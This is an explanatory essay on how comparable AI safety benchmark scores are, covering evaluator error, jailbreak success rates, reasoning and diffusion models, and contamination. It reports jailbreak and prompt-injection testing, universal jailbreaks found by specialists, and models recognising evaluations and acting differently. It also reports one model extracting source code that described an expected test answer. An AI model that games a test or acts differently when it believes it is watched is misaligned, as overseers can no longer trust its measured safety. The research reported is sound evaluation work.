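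MLCommons deals with this by restricting comparisons. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare official results only if they come from the same benchmark, version and language. Companies that publish results from a withdrawn version must describe them as "obsolete", according to Ghosh and colleagues. These rules prevent the regulator's mistake, but readers also can't use the grades to tell whether chatbots have become safer from one version of the benchmark to the next.

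### Whether evaluator errors cancel out

A score can be wrong because the prompts happen to suit one system, a system answers the same prompt differently each time, or the evaluator misjudges a response. Ghosh and colleagues consider the evaluator the largest source of error they have seen. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. They describe its error but give no rate, and they warn that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

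Their defence is that the reference goes through the same evaluator, so its score has the same bias, which "substantially" reduces the effect on grades. The arithmetic supports only part of this:

measured score = true score × (1 − share of violations missed) + (1 − true score) × share of safe responses flagged

Suppose the evaluator misses 10 per cent of violations and flags 2 per cent of safe responses. A reference with a true score of 1 per cent would then receive a measured score of 2.9 per cent, and a system with a true score of 4 per cent would receive 5.5 per cent. The system's grade would be Fair, based on the measured ratio of 1.9, instead of Poor, based on the true ratio of 4. If the 4 per cent system were the reference instead, the other system would be graded Good, with a measured ratio of 0.52, instead of Very Good, with a true ratio of 0.25. When the evaluator's error rates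 are the same for both systems, as they are here, the systems stay in the right order but the ratio moves towards 1.

False alarms can also rule out the top grade, Excellent. If an evaluator flags more than one safe response in a thousand, even a perfectly safe chatbot would normally miss it. MLCommons argues that the large number of prompts limits the impact of mistakes, but this is true only of random mistakes. More prompts don't correct an evaluator that consistently flags too many safe responses.

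MLCommons has since published error rates for the evaluator in a related benchmark, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a system's safeguards). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared the evaluator's verdicts with human judgements of 859 responses. The evaluator missed 16.4 per cent of the violations and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe responses as violations.

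These rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. An evaluator that flagged 37.9 per cent of safe responses would give every system a score of at least about 38 per cent, yet the average score under attack was 18.65 per cent. The evaluator must have flagged a far smaller share of safe responses in the full test than in the human-checked sample, so its error seems to depend heavily on the kind of response. The error may therefore differ between two systems that write in different styles, in which case it would not cancel. Maple and colleagues accept that the errors may cancel unevenly but consider the evaluator stable enough for relative grades.

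Chance matters more in the hazard grades, because each rests on only 1,000 official prompts. If the reference model gives six violating responses for one hazard, a system is graded Very Good if it gives three or fewer and Fair if it gives nine or more. A system whose true rate is also six in a thousand has about a 30 per cent chance of getting a grade other than Good, even with a perfect evaluator.

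### Reasoning, tools and long conversations

MLCommons grades a complete system, including any filters and any documents it looks up. If any part that affects the responses changes, MLCommons treats the result as a different system. For example, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B were both graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output.

The test is a single message followed by a single response. A model that reasons at length before answering can take it, but the grade covers only the settings used in the test. If users can choose how long the model reasons, each setting needs its own grade.

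For a system that uses tools, the grade covers even less, because the standard includes only hazards in the text of the response. An assistant might send a fraudulent email and then reply "Done". The harm is in the email, which the evaluator was not designed to judge.

Version 1.0 also leaves out both harm that develops over a long conversation and attacks by experts who adapt to a system's answers. The AILuminate paper reports a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used a program to improve its prompts step by step. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. A test with fixed prompts can't show whether a system's ratio to the reference would stay the same under such an attack.

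A small chatbot may also be a poor reference for more capable systems. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. Similarly, an agent too weak to complete a harmful task would have a very low harm score, and using it as the reference would make every competent agent look dangerous.

Excessive refusal could distort the reference in the same way. MLCommons acknowledges that a useless system could pass by producing nothing harmful, though it considers this an outlier. If two accessible models refused nearly everything, they would push the reference towards zero and the grades of most useful chatbots towards Poor. MLCommons can exclude developers who tune a system to refuse the test's topics, which offers some protection.

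### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). The five grades and the single-message format stayed the same.

By 2026 the assessment standard had reached version 1.4, which changed how evaluators identify a violation. They now give each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either rating is a violation. Nine people who rated the same 40 responses agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on a scale where 1 is normally perfect agreement) but less well on the two ratings behind it (0.54 and 0.63).

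MLCommons published its first jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. It tests each system with plain prompts and again with the same requests reworked as jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the rise in the share of violating responses between the two tests. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models did as well under attack as on the plain prompts.

Version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark followed in October 2026, with eight open-weight systems and 264 plain prompts. Its average gap was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 for text systems in version 0.5. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this as an improvement in safety, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluator had all changed. The three accessible systems had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier figure, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero.

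The new version also changed which models can be the reference. The reference is still the second-best accessible model on the plain prompts, but the size limit for "accessible" rose from under 15 billion parameters to 31 billion. A change like this can alter the reference, and therefore the grades, even if no new models are released.

The pool of candidates was also very small. Maple and colleagues aimed to test five models in each size class, but changes at the company hosting the models cut the panel from ten to eight. Only three of those were accessible, so the second best accessible model was also the middle one. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped to generate one of the attacks, which may have made it look less resistant than it is. Maple and colleagues calculate that this did not affect Qwen's own grade. They report on individual hazards more cautiously than version 1.0 of the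 safety benchmark did, withholding each system's hazard-level results until they can give proper margins of error.

In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a risk label that would turn benchmark results into a "consistent, comparable indicator" for purchasing and compliance. A changing reference model would matter more for these uses than for research, since a company might buy a system because of its label and keep it for years.

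MLCommons has proposed a scheme for agents that does not use a reference model. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) rates an agent separately for each task, such as booking flights, on levels from R0 to R5. An agent starts at R0 if research suggests it may be able to do the task. To reach R1 it must show that it can, and to reach R2 it must also stay within the task. R3 covers confidentiality, user control and unusual situations, R4 covers resistance to attack, and R5 covers consistent and helpful behaviour.

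These levels resemble the pass levels for body armour, except that an agent has to meet the lower requirements before it can reach a higher level. It must first show that it can do the task, so it can't advance by refusing everything or by being incompetent. Its level also doesn't drop when a competitor improves. But somebody has to decide how reliable an agent must be at each level, and every task needs its own tests. McGregor and colleagues expect thousands of tasks, so they propose building full benchmarks only for those where agents are nearly ready for the market.

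## Does a robustness score mean the same for a different architecture?

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving safely while someone tries to make it misbehave. Testers usually measure it with an attack success rate, and they often quote two such rates to show that one system is safer than another. But the rate depends on the test as well as the system, and in particular on five things:

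- the attack, including whether it adapts to the system's responses
- the number of tries
- the prompts, which determine what the attacker is asking for
- the judge, meaning the person or AI model that decides whether a response counts as a failure
- the system boundary, meaning which filters, tools and settings the tester treats as part of the system

A tester can keep all five the same on paper and still get rates that don't match, because systems with different architectures may react differently to the same attack or confuse the same judge in different ways.

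### Tries, prompts and judges

An attack that succeeds 5 per cent of the time on each independent try fails the other 95 per cent. The chance that it fails ten times running is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. In general:

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Here p is the chance of success on one try. It usually differs between prompts, which affects how quickly the overall rate rises. In this invented example, three systems face the same attack:

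| System | Chance of success per try | Rate with 1 try | Rate with 10 tries | Rate with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% on every prompt | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| B | 10% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| C | 100% on 8% of prompts, 0% on the rest | 8% | 8% | 8% |

System C looks worst when an attacker gets one try and best when the attacker gets ten, so a single rate can't rank the systems for every attacker. A model that varies its answers at random may behave like A, while a system whose filter makes the same decision every time is closer to C.

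*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for using attack success rates to compare safety. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

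They found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison that reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent for two attacks on the chat model Llama 2 13B. For the attack with the higher rate, the researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the other attack, they generated only one response to each prompt. A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

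Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own tests on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings that control how answers are generated. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20 per cent except at the most random settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose much more as the settings became more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. More random settings could therefore make the same model look much less safe in a test that allows 49 tries, but hardly any different in a test that allows one.

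Repeating a harmful prompt can work nearly as well as a purpose-built attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B unmodified harmful prompts 50 times each, 83 per cent of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 attack methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported a success rate of 88 per cent for the best method, though it used a different judge.

The prompts in that earlier study had problems too. Of its 160 supposedly harmful prompts, between 31 and 52 per cent succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any company forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would have a high attack success rate without clearly violating that policy.

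The judge can also favour one system over another. The earlier arithmetic for AILuminate assumed that the evaluator makes the same errors on every system, in which case the systems at least stay in the right order. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the errors differ. Two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. Their measured rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 per cent, which implies these errors:

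| System | Harmful responses the judge catches | Safe responses the judge flags | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system, which few studies do.

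### A standard attack for image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers faced the comparison problem before chatbots became common. Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attacks used to test it, and a weak attack could make a poor defence look strong.

In a hypothetical case, one team reports that its classifier labels 60 per cent of images correctly under attack, while another reports 50 per cent. The first team used a weak attack. Under the same strong attack, the first classifier scores 30 per cent and the second 48 per cent, which reverses their order.

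AutoAttack, released in 2020, is a common test that runs the same four attacks on every classifier without tuning. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on it. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when the attack may change each image by up to a fixed amount. This let researchers compare defences from different papers against the same threat, as armour testers do when they fire the same projectile at every target.

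A standard attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because another attack might find errors that it missed. A defence may also disrupt the standard attack's search without making the classifier any more reliable. RobustBench therefore encouraged researchers to design attacks for each particular defence, and it added the lower scores from such attacks to its leaderboard. Even within image classification, it covered only some architectures. For example, it excluded classifiers that add randomness to their answers, because AutoAttack, its standard attack, might overestimate their robustness.

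*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, but notes that its leaderboard lists only classifiers built for robustness, so readers can't see how much a defence reduces accuracy on normal images. When *VanillaBench* added ordinary classifiers, the newest robust ones came closer to them than early ones had, but a substantial gap remained. The ordinary classifiers serve as a baseline, as shots into bare steel do in a ceramic test.

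Language models are harder to test this way. Testers can hold the size of an attack on an image constant by limiting how much it may change the picture, but an attack on a chatbot has no measure of size that simple. They can limit the number of tries or the money spent, but neither limit puts equal pressure on every system.

### Models that reason before answering

Some models can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, so testers can compare the two modes in the same network. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did this with four models from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families. For each of 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, they generated 32 responses in each mode and recorded whether the model refused more often than not.

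Turning reasoning on left this majority result unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Where the result changed, no model improved on both sets. The Qwen, Olmo and Phi models became more willing to answer, which improved results on harmless prompts and worsened them on harmful ones. GPT-OSS became more likely to refuse, which had the opposite effects.

An attack success rate measures only how a model responds to harmful prompts. By that measure, reasoning made GPT-OSS safer and the other three models less safe, but in all four it mainly changed how readily the model refused requests. A fair comparison between a reasoning model and a chat model therefore also needs to include how often each refuses harmless requests.

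Ri and colleagues also found that much of a model's decision about whether to refuse comes before its visible reasoning. They could predict refusals from the model's internal state at the start of its reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations usually led to the same decision.

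These were fairly small models, and the effect of reasoning may depend on size. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models, including eight sizes of Qwen3, on 1,128 harmful queries. Among the Qwen3 models, reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters), safer in the mid-sized ones, and riskier again in the largest (235 billion). A tester who worked out a correction for reasoning on a mid-sized Qwen3 model would adjust the largest model's score in the wrong direction.

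The overall *SafeRBench* score can't be calculated for ordinary chat models. It combines ten measures. Four describe the model's reasoning, and a fifth compares the risk in the reasoning with the risk in the answer. A model that answers directly has no value for any of these five. To compare Qwen3 with and without reasoning, Gao and colleagues could therefore use only measures of the answer, such as how risky it was and how easily someone could act on it.

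Whether to count the reasoning at all can change a score a great deal. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), five people classified the reasoning and the final answer of each response separately. For StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, the results were:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe reasoning** | 21.4% | 1.3% |
| **Unsafe reasoning** | 25.2% | 52.1% |

The attack success rate is 53.4 per cent if only unsafe answers count as failures, and 78.6 per cent if unsafe reasoning counts too. The better rule depends on whether the attacker can see the reasoning, because harmful detail there matters much less if the developer keeps it hidden. A chat model with no reasoning gets the same score under either rule.

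Judges are also worse at assessing reasoning. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which are AI models that classify text as safe or unsafe, on 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Fourteen did best on prompts and worst on reasoning. WildGuard, one of the classifiers in Ri and colleagues' study, scored 69.9 out of 100 on answers and 59.6 on reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guardrail for reasoning, had a smaller gap, with 86.1 on answers and 84.3 on reasoning. Other AI models supplied most of the labels that Wu and colleagues treated as correct, so part of the difference may reflect disagreement between AI models over unclear cases.

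### Text diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right, one word or piece of a word at a time. A text diffusion model instead starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) reports that this way of writing leads to different safety behaviour and calls for tests that account for the architecture.

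The usual scoring rule can stay the same for a diffusion model, because it requires only the finished text. In *DiffuGuard* (2025), for example, GPT-4o-mini judges whether each response is safe.

The attacks are less likely to carry over to a different architecture. People developed most of the common ones against left-to-right models, so a standard collection mainly tests the weaknesses of those models. If a diffusion model had an attack success rate of 10 per cent on such a collection and a left-to-right chat model had 30 per cent, the diffusion model might be safer, or the attacks might be poorly suited to it. Attacks designed for diffusion models could reverse the ranking, as spaced armour did with the two tungsten rods.

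Measures of quality may have a similar bias. *DiffuGuard* also measures how fluent the responses are by their perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. It uses Llama 2 7B, which writes from left to right. A diffusion model might word things in ways that are harder for Llama to predict but just as clear to people. This is a reason to have people check a sample of the responses, though it isn't evidence that the scores are wrong.

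### Models behind safety filters

Companies that host their own models usually put filters around them, so an attacker has to get past both the filters and the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such systems for the research organisation FAR.AI, using the companies' own services with the filters in place.

They combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced specialist. The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Two smaller rounds removed the weakest attacks. A remaining attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one area.

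| System | Random attacks that were universal | Specialist's attacks that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Both searches rank Grok as less robust than Gemini, and the success rates in the five areas follow nearly the same order under each. But the size of the gap depends on the search. Grok's share of universal jailbreaks is 3.5 times Gemini's for the random attacks but only 1.7 times for the specialist's. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Gemini was harder to break than Grok in this test, but not how many times harder.

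The zeros are also hard to interpret. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Claude and GPT could therefore differ without the test showing it, as could two ceramic tiles that both stop the rod.

Timm and colleagues think the strongest results come from more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Because they tested complete systems, their results don't show how much each layer contributed, or how the underlying models would do alone. That makes little difference to someone using the hosted service, but a score measured with filters doesn't apply to a model people can download, since they can run it without the filters.

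The judge's error rate was uneven here too. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes, including 33 per cent of those in biology. The misses must be more common for some attacks or responses than for others, because the specialist's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. If the biology misses were spread evenly, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold.

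Timm and colleagues consider the comparison between systems sound because the judge's error rates were similar across models. The judge missed 24.7 per cent of successful attacks against Gemini and 23.0 per cent against Grok 4.3. The evidence is weaker for the Claude and GPT models because attacks on them rarely succeeded in early tests, leaving few cases in which to measure how often the judge missed a success.

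None of the 1,500 attacks adapted to a system's responses. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later because of their cost, but expect such attacks to work best against the systems that fixed attacks fail to break. They therefore present their test as a minimum standard, which a system can meet and still be insecure. A system that fails the test lacks defences that its competitors already use.

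The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models using specialists who can change their approach as they go. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The report covers earlier models than the leaderboard does, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they are a good reason not to treat a zero on a fixed test as proof of security.

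### Agents with tools

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents based on 12 models in multi-turn scenarios covering 16 kinds of risk. It averaged the attack success rates given by several judges. Five models had rates of around 50 per cent. The Claude models had the lowest rates, followed by GLM-5.1, which did better than several closed models.

A rate of 50 per cent in these scenarios isn't comparable with 50 per cent in a chat test, even for the same model, because a failure here is a harmful action instead of a harmful answer, and the result also depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Timm and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only chat, so their ranking may not hold when the same models work as agents.

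Agents also make it less clear what counts as one try. If an agent reads 20 documents during a task, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leading it into a harmful action, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent. A tester would therefore report a rate of 1 per cent if counting by document, but about 18 per cent if counting by task. For a chatbot that reads only one document per task, both rates would be 1 per cent.

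Adjusting for how capable each model is would not allow for such differences, because capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. A capability score therefore can't replace testing an agent's robustness directly. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with how often attacks from a public agent-security competition succeeded against them. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

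### Expert hours as a unit

Another approach is to fix the outcome and measure how long a specialist needs to reach it. AISI's chosen outcome is a universal jailbreak that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. This measure resembles a steel equivalent more closely than an attack success rate does, because time, like the thickness of steel, can be any amount. It also works for any architecture, since the specialist can choose whatever attack suits the system.

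AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. A specialist took 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than 7 hours to break the later one. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI's own report is more careful, describing progress as uneven and noting that it can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and kinds of misuse testers choose.

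The kind of misuse can matter as much as the system. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse, which companies have invested heavily in preventing, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single figure for that model would hide this difference and be as incomplete as a single armour rating for the M1.

Luck also affects how long the search takes. If a specialist has the same chance of success in every minute, the times for two equally secure systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison out of 20. AISI's result is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required the specialist to invent something new. Still, timing several specialists working independently on each system would give a much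 better estimate of the ratio than timing one.

A harder problem is that publishing an attack can lower an AI system's rating, whereas publishing the results of a shot doesn't make a steel plate easier to penetrate. The 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else spent discovering the weakness. If the 7-hour attack became public and the company did nothing about it, the next specialist might need only 10 minutes, and the rating would then fall by a factor of 40 without any change to the system.

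Better tools may also reduce the hours a specialist needs to jailbreak a system that hasn't changed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so an hour measured in 2025 isn't equivalent to an hour measured in 2026.

The ratio between two systems would stay the same if better tools shortened all the times by the same proportion, just as the ratio between METR's time horizons stays the same when every human time is wrong by the same factor. But a tool built for the hardest systems may save little time on the easy ones. If it cut the 7 hours to 42 minutes and left the 10 minutes unchanged, the ratio would fall from about 40 to about 4.

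Skill doesn't improve attacks by the same factor on every system either. In the FAR.AI test, the specialist's attacks were about 12 times as likely to be universal as the random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two sets of attacks drew on the same techniques, so the specialist's judgement made roughly twice as much difference against Gemini as against Grok. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its specialists to develop an attack like the 7-hour one, but its figures don't show whether the ratio would be the same for other systems.

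Timm and colleagues measure robustness in dollars, estimating that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's figure is 4.8 times Grok's, although Grok had only 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the cost per attempt and a correction for attacks that largely duplicate each other. If attempts on one system cost more only because its developer charges more, that system will look more robust. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the test gives only a minimum cost. All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues recommend using them to compare systems, not to estimate what an actual attacker would pay.

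## What happens when models outgrow, memorise or recognise the test?

AI developers build each new model knowing how earlier ones scored on the standard tests, and they train it on text that may include the test questions. Measuring an object must not change how it behaves. Steel plate meets this condition easily, but these practices make it hard for AI models to meet. A benchmark can therefore come to measure something different even if its prompts stay the same.

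A safety score can become a less reliable measure of safety in four ways. Scores can bunch up near the best possible result (saturation), test material can get into a model's training data (contamination), and a model may be able to tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness). A safety score can also rise just because models have become generally more capable.

### Scores near the ceiling

When violations are rare, chance can easily make one chatbot look twice as dangerous as another. For example, if two chatbots answer the same 1,000 harmful prompts, one might give 2 responses that violate the safety standard and the other 4, for violation rates of 0.2 and 0.4 per cent. If the two were equally safe, and each of the six violations was equally likely to come from either, the split would be at least as uneven as 2 to 4 about 69 per cent of the time.

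A tester can check this with the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two rates typically varies by chance:

standard error of the difference = √[(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and rates of 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.2-point difference between the rates. Testers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. They would need nearly 12,000 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference this small. If the rates were 20 and 40 per cent, 1,000 prompts would be plenty, because the difference would be ten times the standard error.

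Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and are nearing the highest level yet observed. They compared the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count depends on how they estimated chance variation. They used the square root of the number of questions to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so a test with 1,000 questions counted as if it had about 32. When they used the actual number, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the benchmarks' ranking by saturation remained much the same.

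Safety tests saturate too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them.

Testers can make differences between models visible again by giving the attacker more tries. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate over 15 tries was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from a single-try test.

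Harder prompts also help, but the way testers choose them can favour some models. OpenAI's set of fixed jailbreaks came from AI attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to do worse on it. In an extreme case, two models each fail 10 per cent of a large set of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed, the first model's pass rate drops to zero while the second's stays at 90 per cent, even though both did equally well on the full set.

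### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a question may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Something similar can happen with safety prompts. Suppose a model gives violating responses to 10 per cent of fresh prompts, but was trained on 60 per cent of a benchmark's prompts and learned to refuse them. Its measured violation rate is then 4 per cent, although it is no safer with any other prompt.

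Researchers can look for memorised questions by hiding part of a question, such as an answer option, and asking the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly filled in the missing parts of existing benchmarks substantially more often than those of newly generated ones. This suggests that they had memorised some of the older material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

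Comparing results on public and hidden questions is a more direct way to find out, and two recent comparisons found no sign that models gain from questions being public. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from its public and private questions. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public set. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 hidden ones. The 28 models tested scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public questions, and only seven did better on them.

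These results are reassuring about the two benchmarks but provide little evidence about older ones. Both comparisons come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the models had probably had little or no chance to train on the public questions. *AusClinBench* also warns that its comparison is not a test of contamination. Its public questions may be harder, which could conceal a small gain from memory. Zhu's audit of older benchmarks found that six of nine anchors worked differently for newer models. This evidence is less direct, but it concerns tests that developers had had time to train on.

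GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a security benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5 per cent. The benchmark uses known software flaws that may have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI also built a new version dated June to August 2026.

New questions become less useful once they are published, so many testers keep some hidden, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts. But outsiders can't check a hidden test. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) says that public data allow reproducible research and fair comparison, but also let developers train on the test. Chouldechova and colleagues pointed out that many supposedly harmful prompts were harmless, which they could do only because they could read them. Even hidden prompts aren't fully secret when a company hosts its own model, because the tester has to send them to that company's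 computers.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping the test set private deals with only one. Another kind arises during a test run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. Secret questions would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from extracting the source code that described an expected answer in METR's test. The five categories are hard to apply, though, and two outside coders who tried agreed only weakly.

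Keeping a benchmark private does not seem to prevent saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

### Telling a test from real use

A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently in it. In this invented example, three models each recognise half of their tests, and all three would give violating responses 10 per cent of the time in real use:

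| Model | Violation rate in tests it recognises | Violation rate in other tests | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Model A behaves better when it recognises a test, B behaves the same, and C behaves worse, perhaps because it responds as if nothing real were at stake. All three recognise tests equally often, so recognition rates alone can't show which of their scores to trust.

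Recognition is difficult to measure. Researchers can ask the model, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs in its internal activity, and the three methods often disagree. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an example from AISI. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent. But the rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent between the two models, so counting only those remarks would have suggested that awareness was declining.

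*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in six models with public weights. A simple measure of each model's internal activity could pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time when paired with a real user's message. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it recognised the test, and the internal measure hardly predicted which responses would contain one. The measure may also partly reflect differences in style and subject between the test prompts and the users' messages.

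To find out whether researchers can detect silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried for reading the model's internal activity reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. With a prompt that reminded it of its model family, the model marked 99.7 per cent of questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU, 14.8 per cent of messages from real users and only 5.0 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. This model, at least, responded far more to exam-style questions than to the kind of request that safety testers use.

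Some leading commercial models often mention being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7 per cent at the first setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo found few signs of misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence either way, because the rate of these remarks was high and its testing time was short. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as "significant, and not always verbalized".

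The best evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter its internal activity, a technique called steering. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered several models towards and away from test awareness and gave them harmful tasks. Without steering, QwQ carried out 36.2 per cent of the tasks in realistic scenarios. This rose to 56.3 per cent when they steered it towards awareness and fell to 28.8 per cent when they steered it away. When they steered Qwen3 away from awareness, its rate instead rose from 20.1 to 41.8 per cent. Ordinary tests could therefore overstate the danger of QwQ in real use and understate that of Qwen3.

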